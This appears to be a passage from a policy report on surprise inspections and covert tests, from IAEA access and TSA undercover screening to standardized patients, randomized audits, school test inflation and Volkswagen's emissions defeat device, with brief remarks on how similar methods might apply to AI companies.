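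Enrichment plants are the hardest case. They spin uranium gas through linked chains of centrifuges, called cascades, to raise the share of the isotope that splits easily. A power station needs uranium with a few percent of that isotope and a bomb needs about 90 percent, but the same machines can produce both. The design of the centrifuges is a commercial secret that could also help another country build a bomb, so operators didn't want inspectors to move freely through the cascade halls. In the early 1980s, six countries worked out a compromise with the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, for plants that enrich to no more than 5 percent. Under this arrangement, called limited-frequency unannounced access, inspectors can ask to see a cascade hall without warning, and the operator has to let them in within two hours. They may do this only about four to 12 times a year, depending on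 the plant's size. Inside, they follow an agreed route, look for changes in the pipework and measure radiation. They can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of highly enriched uranium.

The two-hour delay is meant to give the operator time to cover the centrifuges, but it is longer than it took to warn the crews at Upper Big Branch. It is safe only if an operator who has misused a cascade needs more than two hours to restore it and remove the traces. Uranium particles are very hard to remove.

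Factories that make reactor fuel pose a different problem, because material is always moving through them and inspectors can't check a shipment that has already left. Under short-notice random inspections, the operator records each item in a "mailbox", a log that nobody can alter afterward, before knowing whether anyone will check it. The operator then keeps the item on site for an agreed time, and inspectors arrive on random days to compare the log with what is there.

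Suppose that a factory holds each shipment for seven days and inspectors come ten times a year. The visits then cover about 70 of the 365 days, so each shipment has a 19 percent chance of a check. An operator who falsified one shipment would probably get away with it. But an operator who falsified ten, spread across the year, would have a chance of

1 − 0.81^10 ≈ 0.88

of having at least one checked. This suits the IAEA because a country needs a good deal of material for a weapon, and taking it a little at a time gives inspectors many chances. It works less well against a single large theft.

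Since 1997 many countries have accepted an "additional protocol", which lets IAEA inspectors visit places beyond the declared nuclear plants. The IAEA gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already on the site and want to see another building, and in exceptional cases less. The country can ask for managed access, in which the two sides agree on how to protect secrets during the visit. Staff might cover equipment, switch off screens or steer the inspectors along a particular route. But these arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing what it needs to establish that nothing undeclared is going on. An inspector who isn't allowed to look at a machine might still be able to swab the floor beside it. Inspectors of AI companies that guard their models as trade secrets would face a similar conflict between secrecy and verification.

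The protocol also requires a country to give inspectors visas that last at least a year and allow repeated entry, so that visa applications don't reveal when a trip is planned. But the country still knows who might come, since it can reject individual inspectors in advance.

Unannounced inspections have found problems that announced visits might have missed. In January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit to Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, found two centrifuge cascades connected in a way that differed substantially from what Iran had declared, according to Gulf News' *UN starts stricter checks after Iran boosts nuclear enrichment*. The IAEA responded by inspecting the plant more often.

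All of this depends on the country continuing to let inspectors in. After attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA lost regular access to the plants that had been hit. The agency aims to detect within a month the loss of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, and by the end of July it was telling Iran that a check of its stock was overdue (IAEA, 2026). In February 2026 Iran wrote that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". By then, inspectors had visited nearly all of the undamaged plants at least once, according to CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. The IAEA cannot fine a government or close a plant, and its main sanction is to report the country to the UN Security Council. An OSHA inspector who is turned away can ask a judge for a warrant, but the IAEA has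 to rely on other governments to make Iran let its inspectors in.

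## Mystery shoppers and other covert tests

Covert testers come in the way any other customer or patient would. Retail chains hire firms to send them into their shops, governments send them through airport security, and researchers send them to doctors. Unlike a nuclear inspector, they don't need the operator to let them in, and the people inside don't know who they are.

A covert tester doesn't have to identify herself, so she can observe ordinary behavior until someone recognizes her. At American airports, testers were soon recognized.

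### Building a covert test

The designer of a covert test first picks a behavior that an outsider can mark as right or wrong, such as whether a screener finds the gun in a bag. "The staff are helpful" is too vague. The designer then writes a script that gives staff a chance to do the right thing. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*, sent actors to primary care practices in New Jersey with four scripts about diabetes and back pain. Their checklist included whether the doctor gave a patient who smoked the help that federal guidelines recommend or just said to quit.

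When an actor plays a patient from a script, the researchers know how the doctor should respond. Somebody who watches a doctor give a real patient antibiotics usually can't tell whether the patient needed them. But Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019) explain in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* that if an actor describes the chest pain of heart disease and the doctor prescribes antibiotics and sends him home, the doctor has made a mistake. Every doctor also sees the same case, so none scores badly for having sicker patients.

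Testers have to pass as ordinary, which takes more than acting. In New Jersey, one staff member at each practice knew about the test, booked the actors in although they had no insurance, and kept their visits out of the billing records. This made the visits possible, but it also meant that someone at every site could have exposed the test.

Testers fill in a checklist soon after the visit, and many carry a hidden recorder. The person scoring the recording should not know which site it came from, because they may expect the worst from a site with a bad reputation. The designer decides in advance what a failure will lead to, such as retraining, a fine, new equipment or another test. Airport security has struggled most with this last step.

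### How many tests

Suppose that staff get a fraction f of encounters wrong. The chance that n tests reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If one encounter in ten goes wrong, ten tests have a 65 percent chance of catching at least one failure, and 29 tests have a 95 percent chance, since 0.9^29 is about 0.047. If only one encounter in a hundred goes wrong, a 95 percent chance requires 299 tests.

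The same formula shows how much comfort to take from a clean result. If all n tests go well, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result is the f for which (1 − f)^n = 0.05. For small f this works out at about

3 / n

If staff pass 30 covert tests without a failure, they could still be failing one time in ten. It takes 300 clean tests to lower that upper limit to one in a hundred.

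The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Twenty-nine tests at one checkpoint during one shift mostly measure one team, much as hundreds of scores from one Danish hospital mostly measured that hospital. The formula also assumes that staff never recognize the testers. If they recognize half of them and make no mistakes with those, a failure rate of 10 percent looks like 5 percent, and it takes 59 tests instead of 29 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. Running more tests makes finding a failure more likely, but the estimated rate will still settle at 5 percent.

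### Guns and fake bombs at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs or oversees passenger screening at about 440 American airports. In 2015, undercover investigators working for the inspector general of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, tried to get weapons and fake explosives through checkpoints. Screeners failed 67 of the 70 tests, according to results leaked to ABC News. One tester set off the metal detector, and the screener who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Zenko writes in *How Not to Red Team* that the inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress the testers had no special background or training.

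If these were 70 independent tests at randomly chosen checkpoints, the true failure rate would be between 88 and 99 percent. The uncertainty is wider than that because the tests probably came from only eight airports, the number The Washington Times (2015) reported for what seems to be the same round of tests. Still, no plausible correction would make three successes in 70 a good result.

The secretary of homeland security ordered a plan of action within 24 hours of seeing the preliminary results, according to the department's inspector general (DHS OIG 2015). The TSA's acting director lost the job. The agency retrained its screeners, and passengers stood in longer lines in early 2016.

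It is much harder to say whether screeners got better at finding bombs, because the government classifies the results and the public can compare rounds only through leaks. The inspectors general's public statements are not encouraging. Roth told Congress in 2015 that tests of certain systems had shown no improvement, despite billions of dollars spent on technology. A later round again found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, according to International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*.

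#### The familiar test bag

The TSA's own covert tests, which local officers ran at their own airports, had produced better results, but by 2015 the agency suspected that the pass rates were too high. It hired a contractor to send outsiders to 40 airports, and the screeners did worse against them. Zenko quotes TSA officials explaining to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that local offices had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not know and had resorted to new hires, the National Guard and FBI staff.

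The TSA redesigned its program in 2016, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that the problem persisted. Headquarters teams and some 80 local teams now ran the same test scenarios so that the agency could compare their results. In each of three six-month periods from late 2016 to early 2018, checkpoint screeners caught more of the local teams' items than of the headquarters teams'. The gap exceeded the TSA's limit for trustworthy results. For checked baggage, the two sets of results agreed well enough. One possible reason is that the people who screen checked bags do not usually see the passenger.

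GAO's auditors also observed tests in person. At one airport, the official in charge of the local tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener told the auditors that colleagues often recognized tests because the testers always used the same bag. (Volkswagen's cars similarly had software that recognized official emissions tests.) Screeners passed every local test the auditors watched but failed many of the headquarters tests. The TSA nevertheless reported the local results to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of how well screening worked.

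A separate TSA office, called Inspection, keeps its tests more secret. Its teams wait until just before they begin to tell the airport's security director they are there. They test several checkpoints at once and then leave, because screeners who have seen one test warn the others. The testers have a prepared story about the purpose of their trip, and analysts discard any result from a screener who has met the same test item before. These precautions make the results more reliable but allow only a few tests per trip, so the office has to visit many airports, which it picks at random.

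#### After the failure

Inspection's better data led to few fixes. Starting in 2015, it referred nine weaknesses it had found through covert tests to a new TSA process for fixing them. By September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of them, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. Local directors did not have to act on recommendations from the other testing program. Testers had to record whether each screener had failed because of a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or not taking the task seriously enough. The testers GAO observed said they chose one of the three by default after ruling out the other two.

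In 2025 the inspector general's testers went back to the checkpoints. They questioned whether the scanners could find threats hidden in shoes, which passengers had just been allowed to keep on. The department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 named people, none of them TSA leaders, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The final report came out in November 2025. Kristi Noem, then secretary, told lawmakers that the department had already carried out all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this. The TSA had not sent even the formal response that federal rules require within 90 days.

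Covert tests of airport screening have measured it well whenever outsiders ran them, but there is little public evidence that they improved it for long. A deterrence model would not predict much improvement either, because screeners rarely meet testers and an agency faces little penalty if it does not have to fix what the testers find.

### Actors in the doctor's office

Doctors have less to fear from covert tests, because the researchers who run them almost never punish anyone. Saul Weiner, a physician in Chicago, led one of the best-known studies, reported in the medical press by Moyer (2010). Between 2007 and 2009, actors made 399 visits to 111 internists in Chicago and Milwaukee. Each actor dropped two hints, one about a possible medical complication and one about something in the patient's life, such as money or transport, that might affect treatment. In some versions of the script,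 a doctor who followed up a hint found a real problem, and in others the doctor found nothing important.

The doctors followed up 63 percent of the medical hints and 51 percent of the personal ones. When neither hint led anywhere, 73 percent of their treatment plans were free of errors. The figure fell to 38 percent when there was a medical complication, 22 percent when the complication was personal, and 9 percent when there were both. The researchers built an opportunity for error into every visit, so these figures don't show how often doctors make errors in everyday practice. But an inspector who read the patients' charts would probably have missed most of the errors involving personal complications. For example, a doctor who never asks whether a patient can afford his insulin will write that she raised the dose, which looks reasonable on paper.

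Doctors may do worse when they don't know they are being tested. *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error* (Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey, 2011) compared the internists with 59 final-year medical students who had seen the same actors in the same roles but knew they were acting. The internists' odds of following up the medical hint were 0.45 times the students' odds, and their odds of writing an appropriate plan were 0.43 times the students' odds. The researchers assumed that experienced doctors are at least as competent as students, and concluded that a covert test is 1.5 to 2.3 times harder than an announced one. Part of the gap may have other causes, since students have recent practice at examinations with actors and internists have full waiting rooms. But a full waiting room is part of the ordinary work that a covert test is meant to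 measure.

#### Whether doctors spot the actors

*Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, includes three reports in which clinicians recognized about 3 percent of the actors posing as patients. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a Chinese study of online doctors, counted none as recognized because no doctor voiced suspicion, though a doctor who suspects may say nothing. In one small pilot, emergency-medicine residents recognized 44 percent of the actors who reached them.

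After each of 217 visits, the New Jersey team emailed the doctor or nurse practitioner to reveal that one of their patients had been an actor and to ask whether they had suspected it at the time. In 19 cases they had, in 73 they had believed the patient was real, and in the other 125 they did not reply. That puts detection at 9 percent of all visits, or 21 percent of those with an answer. Hindsight may have inflated these figures, since the clinicians already knew about the actor when they answered. Those who suspected an actor did not perform measurably better than the rest, though 19 visits are too few to rule out a modest difference.

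Actors posing as patients are harder to spot than airport testers. In New Jersey, each doctor saw four different actors in 18 months, each with a different complaint, and there was no reused bag to recognize. The doctors also had little to gain from spotting them.

#### Whether feedback improved care

In New Jersey, each doctor received two visits, then a report and a coaching call, then two more visits. The share of recommended steps they carried out rose from 46 to 56 percent. Most of the gain came from a few areas. Doctors gave smokers proper help in 58 percent of the relevant visits, up from 24, and identified depression in 70 percent, up from 52. They got no better at dealing with patients who skipped their diabetes medicine or resisted cancer screening.

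No group of doctors got visits without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from knowing that actors were visiting. The study did compare insurance claims, which record the care of real patients, with those from similar practices. Costs for diabetes and depression grew more slowly in the participating practices, while costs for smoking, cancer screening and back pain grew faster. But the actors saw no improvement in diabetes care or cancer screening, so it is doubtful that the feedback caused those differences in cost. No actor visited after the final round of feedback, so it is unclear whether the gains lasted.

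The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US military, tried a version without actors. Patients volunteered to carry a recorder into their own appointments, either hidden or in plain view, whichever they preferred. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, analyzed 4,496 recordings of 666 clinicians at six sites. Four sites began receiving feedback at different times, in random order, which helps separate its effect from any general trend. Before feedback, clinicians dealt with 67 percent of the problems in patients' lives that came up, and afterward they dealt with 72 percent. Patients whose clinicians had taken their problems into account were more likely to be doing better four to six months later, as judged by staff who did not know how the visit had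 scored.

Weiner and colleagues also estimated that the program avoided 987 hospital stays and saved about $25 million, at a cost of $337,000. That saving seems large for a change in behavior of five percentage points, and emergency visits did not fall. The evidence for the improvement itself is stronger, but it comes from clinicians who kept getting feedback. A much smaller study of trainee pediatricians, *Covert audio recording of the clinical encounter to identify learning needs*, found no significant change after feedback, but it had only 13 recordings.

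The VA clinicians did equally well whether or not the patient revealed the recorder. They all knew that any patient might be carrying one, so they may have stopped adjusting their behavior to recorders, or behaved a little better with everyone. If they behaved better with everyone, the threat of a test was improving ordinary care.

### Pairs, purchases and phone calls

Some failures, such as racial discrimination, do not show up in a single visit. A landlord who tells a black applicant that an apartment is taken may be telling the truth. Researchers and fair-housing groups therefore send two testers who have matching incomes, jobs and family histories and differ only in race, then compare what the landlord tells them. Kwan and colleagues note that this method, called an "audit study", is well established in research on housing and jobs. They have used a variant on doctors to see whether men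 and women with identical symptoms get the same care.

Suppose that 100 pairs of testers, each with one white and one black tester, ask about advertised apartments. In 70 cases the landlord offers the apartment to both testers, and in 10 to neither. In 15 cases only the white tester gets an offer, and in 5 only the black tester does. The 80 pairs treated alike don't show which tester landlords prefer. If race made no difference, the other 20 would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4 percent of the time. The 10-point difference between 15 percent and 5 percent is a cautious estimate of discrimination. The 15 percent alone would overstate it, because some of those apartments were rented to someone else between the two visits.

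Paired testing gives good evidence about a city but weak evidence about any one landlord, who may have had an innocent reason for a single refusal. Investigators generally need to send more pairs of testers to bring a case against him. The testers also don't sign a lease, so they can't find out how the landlord treats tenants who move in.

Regulators use undercover purchases where one failure is enough to show a violation. For example, an underage buyer asks for cigarettes, and the shopkeeper either sells them or doesn't. Investigators commonly tell the buyer not to lie about her age or show a false identity card, which keeps the test fair but makes her easier to refuse than a teenager buying for herself, who might do either. Shopkeepers can also learn to pass by refusing every unfamiliar teenager while still selling to the ones they know, just as some Chilean fishmongers hid the banned hake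 and kept selling it. The failure rate can then fall even if teenagers buy as many cigarettes as before.

Covert testers who work by telephone need no physical disguise. *Simulated patient methodology applied in health services research* (Pachanov, Könsgen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies that used simulated patients, and 43 percent of the reports included calls. In the United States, many of the callers were checking whether doctors would see patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Callers can also check an insurer's list of doctors by picking names at random, ringing the numbers and asking for an appointment. Staff who recognize the caller cannot make a dead number work or bring back a doctor who has retired. The test still has to be secret from the insurer, which could otherwise correct only the sampled entries. An outsider could check an AI company's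 service in a similar way, through an ordinary customer's account.

### Objections to covert tests

A covert tester sees only what the public sees, so she can judge a restaurant's dining room but not its cold store. An actor cannot fake a pregnancy or an injury, and Kwan and colleagues add that nobody has yet validated the method for the repeated visits that a long illness requires. Covert tests therefore cannot replace inspectors who have the right to enter areas closed to the public. Still, actors can assess more than the doctor. In *Unannounced standardized patients*, Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014) also had them assess the medical assistants and how easy it was to find one's way around the clinic.

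A tester can also check the paperwork that ordinary inspectors rely on. Schwartz and colleagues compared the New Jersey recordings with what the doctors wrote in the patients' charts. Before feedback, 18 percent of the checklist items appeared in the notes but could not be heard on the recordings. After feedback, the figure was 16 percent. Some of these items may have been examinations that made no sound, but an inspector with only the chart could not have made the comparison.

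A harder objection is that these tests depend on lying to people who have not agreed to it. A common answer is to get consent in advance for a visit at an unknown time, as the New Jersey team did. Just under half of the reports that Pachanov and colleagues reviewed mentioned warning staff in this way, and most of the others gave no information on this. But asking for consent changes the sample. In New Jersey 59 of 64 clinicians agreed, while only 17 of 51 trainee pediatricians did, and those who refuse may be the ones whose care most needs checking.

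Researchers can also ask an ethics committee to waive consent. Two committees waived it for *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, a study in Mumbai and Patna. They accepted that doctors there met often enough to warn each other about the actors posing as patients, and that the risk to doctors and actors was minimal. The researchers trained the actors to avoid hazards such as injections. The case for waiving consent seems even stronger at an airport, where a real attacker gives no notice and a bag search is not a private conversation.

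Staff may resent the deception even when they agreed to it months earlier. The most public dispute over this concerned Weiner's work at the VA. In June 2015, Mike Coffman, who chaired the oversight subcommittee of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2015), wrote to the department that actors had taken appointments and laboratory tests from real veterans while the VA was in trouble over long waiting times. He also complained that the project damaged trust between doctors and patients, and that warning the doctors about hidden microphones had biased the results. These last two complaints conflict, since a warning is the usual remedy for a breach of trust. The complaint about appointments is harder to dismiss, though a few hundred visits over two years and 14 practices is a small burden. It doesn't apply to real patients who carry recorders into appointments they need anyway.

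The local union objected that the recording program changed its members' working conditions without notice. The project's staff replied that they removed names before sharing anything and that "there are no consequences for ignoring the data". These terms made the program easier to accept, but they also meant that improvement depended on goodwill. Among the feedback meetings listed in one of the project's reports, attendance by senior physicians fell from 15 in November 2013 to five the following September, and the team later began to send weekly emails. A penalty tied to the recordings might have raised attendance, but it would also have given the doctors a reason to look for the microphone.

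## Changing what is examined and who examines it

Surprise visitors and covert testers can examine only a small part of what an organization does. If they examine the same part every time, staff learn which part it is, just as airport screeners learned to recognize the test bag. Staff then have reason to focus on that part and neglect the rest, even if they never know when the next check will come. An inspectorate can respond by changing what it examines or whom it sends.

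### Twenty requirements out of 200

Suppose a hospital must meet 200 requirements and an inspector has time to check 20 per visit. Meeting each requirement costs the hospital 1 unit between visits, and it pays a penalty F for each unmet requirement she finds.

Suppose an inspector checks 20 of a hospital's 200 requirements on each visit, and each requirement costs the hospital 1 unit to meet. If she checks the same 20 every time, any penalty above 1 unit per violation makes the hospital meet those 20, but no penalty makes it meet the other 180. If she picks 20 at random after she arrives, each requirement has a 1-in-10 chance of being checked, so the hospital meets all 200 if the penalty is above 10 units and none if it is below 10.

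With a penalty of 5, the inspector can concentrate the risk, as Lazear's police do by announcing which stretches of road they are watching. If she publishes a list of 80 requirements and checks 20 of them at random, the expected penalty for failing any one is 1.25, so the hospital meets all 80.

A random draw also gives her better information. Suppose the hospital meets the 20 requirements it expects her to check and half of the other 180, or 55 percent of all 200. It would score 100 percent on the fixed list but an average of 55 percent on random draws. If the hospital instead breaks only 10 of the 200, none of them on the fixed list, checking that list will never turn up a violation, but a random draw of 20 has a 66 percent chance of including at least one.

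But scores based on randomly chosen items are hard to compare over time. If each inspection checks only 20 items, a hospital whose actual compliance stays at 55 percent will get scores on two visits that differ by 15 points or more about 40 percent of the time, just by chance. A minister would learn little from these scores about whether the hospital has improved.

A random draw can also miss the worst hazards. If one of the 200 requirements is to keep the fire exits unlocked, inspectors won't check it on nine visits in ten. A common solution is to check the most serious requirements every time and draw the rest at random. If an inspector always checks the 10 most serious and draws another 10 from the remaining 190, the hospital always has reason to keep its exits unlocked. But the chance of a check on each of the 190 falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 19. To make the hospital meet those, the penalty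 has to exceed 19 times the cost of complying, instead of 10 times.

She could also divide the requirements into 10 themes and cover one per visit, which would let her bring a specialist and examine that subject in depth. But if she works through the themes without repeating any, the hospital can neglect each one for nine visits after she covers it, and it will know the theme of the tenth visit in advance. Picking the theme at random from all 10 each time avoids this.

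Finally, the inspector can check whatever is most likely to go wrong or would do the most harm. This finds more problems per visit, as the Gujarat pollution regulator's own choices did. But a hospital that can work out how she judges risk can again predict what she will check, and she may never look at hazards that nobody has thought of.

The Joint Commission's random one-day surveys covered a fixed set of areas, which the Commission published, and others that changed. For 2006, the "fixed performance areas" for hospitals were assessment and care, medication management, patient safety, and that year's National Patient Safety Goals, according to *JCAHO unveils 2006 fixed performance areas*. *Fixed performance areas listed for random surveys* (2006) reported a different list, including information management, for outpatient surgery programs under the separate ambulatory standards.

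This was less predictable than a list of 20 items, because "medication management" covers much of what a hospital does. A hospital preparing for it might improve a lot of real care. The changing part was probably less of a surprise than it sounds, since managers already knew about the past failures and complaints it covered.

### Unpredictable audits

Financial auditors often return to the same client every year, and the client's staff can learn their habits. If the staff notice that the auditors check every invoice above $50,000 and count stock only in the main warehouse, a dishonest manager could invent invoices for $49,000 or claim to hold extra stock in another warehouse.

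The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, instructs auditors in its rule *AS 2301* to include "an element of unpredictability" in what they test from year to year. They might test accounts that would normally be too small to matter, pick items below their usual cutoff, change the timing of tests, arrive unannounced or visit different locations. The rule sets no minimum, so a firm could probably satisfy it with a few token changes.

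The PCAOB also inspects audit firms, every year for those with more than 100 listed clients and at least once every three years for most others. According to its *2026 Inspection Procedures* (2026), inspectors choose which of a firm's audits to review, and the firm cannot limit or influence the choice. They choose some at random and most by risk, according to *Basics of Inspections*. Within each audit they concentrate on complex areas, areas where an error would matter most, and recurring faults. Because they review finished audits, a firm that wants to do well has to conduct every audit as if they might pick it.

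Because inspectors choose most audits by risk, the share of reviewed audits with serious deficiencies doesn't show investors how common such deficiencies are in all audits. The share can also change when inspectors judge risk differently, even if the firms work exactly as before. At the four largest firms, it was 26 percent in the 2023 inspections, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that luck explains the latest drop at 1 in 14,000. Its author doubts that all four firms improved so much at once. He suspects that the regulator has become more lenient since the government replaced most of its board and cut its budget, but he also asks whether it changed how it selects audits. The randomly chosen audits could help answer that question, because changes in how inspectors judge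 risk don't affect which ones they draw.

The PCAOB's new board plans to look at a firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. A firm can write a good quality-control manual before inspectors arrive, much as nursing homes wrote goals into their care plans. Inspectors would still have to sample finished audits to see whether the firm follows its manual.

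### Test scores that do not carry over

School tests show what can happen when an examination stays the same for years. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied third-graders in a large, poor American school district that published each school's results. The district used one commercial test ("Test C") until 1986, then switched to another ("Test B"). Both report scores in grade equivalents, in which a tenth is worth about a month of school. When the district tested its third-graders each spring, the national average was about 3.7.

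In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics on Test C. The next year the median school scored 3.7 on Test B, and by 1990 that score had risen to 4.3, which looked like steady improvement. In 1990 Koretz and colleagues gave Test C to 840 students in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, four months lower than in 1986. On up-to-date national norms the score was 3.7, six months below the same schools' score on Test B. In five of the 36 schools, the gap between the tests was a year or more.

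The gap probably doesn't come from students trying less hard on a test that did not count. The researchers gave another sample of students a second version of Test B, with different questions and no consequences, and those students scored within about a month of their official results. This also suggests that teachers had not just drilled particular questions. The researchers then wrote a test of the same mathematics in other formats, including open-ended questions. Even after the researchers allowed for its greater difficulty, students scored seven months lower on it than on Test B. They concluded that teachers were concentrating on content specific to the official test.

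The results for reading were less clear. Reading scores on Test C had also fallen by four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B.

The study covered one grade in one district, with no comparison district where the results didn't matter. It shows that gains on one test did not carry over to another, but it is weaker evidence that pressure to raise scores was the cause. A critic writes in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the evidence for that link is "less than abundant" and notes that neither the district nor its tests have been identified. The researchers had promised anonymity because taking part was a political risk for the district, and other districts refused for that reason. Three years earlier, a doctor, John Cannell, had reported that almost every state claimed to be above the national average, and Linn and two colleagues found that national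 test results did not fully support the gains behind such claims.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress tests a sample of students nationwide and has no consequences for their schools. Researchers still use it to check state test scores. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) note that if score inflation is real, scores on state tests should rise faster than scores on the national one, especially in the first years of a new state test. But states sometimes change the content and standards of their tests, which makes the trends harder to compare.

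A test can also be designed to check how much its scores depend on familiarity with the test. A research project described by the Institute of Education Sciences, the US government's education research agency, aimed to find predictable patterns in tests and see whether scores rose more on the predictable parts. It also planned to develop "self-monitoring assessments". If students get 90 percent of the familiar kinds of question right and 60 percent of the new ones, the 30-point gap roughly measures how much of their score comes from knowing the test, as long as the new questions are no harder. An inspector could likewise compare a hospital's results on the fixed core with its results on the random items. Developers of AI tests have similar reasons to keep some questions secret and replace them often.

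### The cars that knew the test

In the United States, a manufacturer must show that a new car meets the limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx) before selling it. The test takes place in a laboratory on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a published drive cycle, which fixes the car's speed at each moment. The fixed cycle lets regulators compare cars fairly, but because it is published, engineers also know exactly what the car's sensors will detect during a test.

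In its 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted how it had used its knowledge of the standard drive cycles to cheat on US emissions tests. In 2006, supervisors of a new diesel engine for the American market realized that they could not meet the stricter NOx limits due in 2007 and still build a car that enough people would buy. Engineers adapted an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software that recognized the drive cycles. The car met the limit during a test, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. Some engineers objected, but in November 2006 a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

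Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and used the steering wheel's angle to recognize tests more reliably, since drivers don't steer on a dynamometer. Volkswagen also installed the change in older cars during maintenance and told customers it was an improvement.

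The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also checked a few dozen cars a year that were already in use, but it missed Volkswagen's defeat-device software, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). More checks on the same test cycle would not have helped, because the software would have detected those too.

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, hired West Virginia University to test diesel cars on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for three cars, which were fitted with portable equipment and driven on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. One car exceeded the NOx limit by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor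 of 5 to 20. Both were Volkswagens, and both were below the limit when Californian regulators tested them on the official cycle. The third car met the limit everywhere except in the mountains, where it was about 10 times over.

A gap between road and laboratory emissions does not prove cheating. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, told WVU Today (2017) that road emissions three or four times the laboratory figure, averaged over a trip, would not surprise him. The gaps for the two Volkswagens were mostly much larger, and regulators began asking the company why.

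For more than a year, Volkswagen's staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults. California's regulators, working with the EPA, ran more tests, asked more specific questions, and then threatened not to approve the 2016 models. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulators that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer. The company admitted the cheating two weeks later. About 590,000 cars had the software, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, on top of earlier settlements worth billions.

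A week after it publicly accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for such software. But as of 2017 the United States still had no on-road emission standard for cars, according to Carder.

In 2014 an EU working group was already drafting rules to add road tests to type approval, the check that a new model must pass before it goes on sale. Members of the group supplied most of the European data for a report by the ICCT (2014), which covered 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. Since September 2017, new models in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. The driver spends 90 to 120 minutes in town, in the country and on motorways, with measuring equipment on board. Traffic and weather differ on every trip, so software has no fixed cycle to recognize.

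The EU kept the fixed laboratory test, which still lets regulators compare one model with another, but set a looser limit for the more variable road test. At first, a car on the road could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, partly to allow for errors in the portable equipment and partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. The EU later tightened this. The road test still covers only certain conditions, such as a range of temperatures and altitudes, so a manufacturer could design a car to stay clean within them and pollute more outside them.

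### Sending a different examiner

An inspectorate can also keep the same checklist but change who carries out the check. An auditor who returns to the same site may look where she looked last time, or may have become friendly with the managers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) tested whether this matters, using 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers followed their customers' rules on matters such as child labor, wages and fire safety.

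The researchers compared audits of the same factory. Teams with at least one member who had audited the factory before reported 4 percent fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5. The researchers adjusted for the tendency of later audits to find fewer violations whoever carries them out. The auditing company assigned people mainly by language and availability, so it probably was not sending familiar auditors to better factories. The researchers couldn't tell whether returning auditors overlooked violations or chose not to report them. Unannounced audits found about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

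Replacing a returning auditor with a beginner can do more harm than good. Short and colleagues found that teams with longer-serving members reported more violations, although the benefit shrank with each additional year. Their estimates imply that a team reports roughly a sixth fewer violations if its longest-serving member has been with the company for one year rather than five. That loss is about four times the gain from using somebody new to the factory. Training also helped, and teams that included women reported 5 to 7 percent more violations than all-male teams. Given the effect of experience, an auditing company would do best to replace a returning auditor with an equally experienced one. Several managers at auditing companies told the researchers that returning auditors could work faster, so rotation also takes more time.

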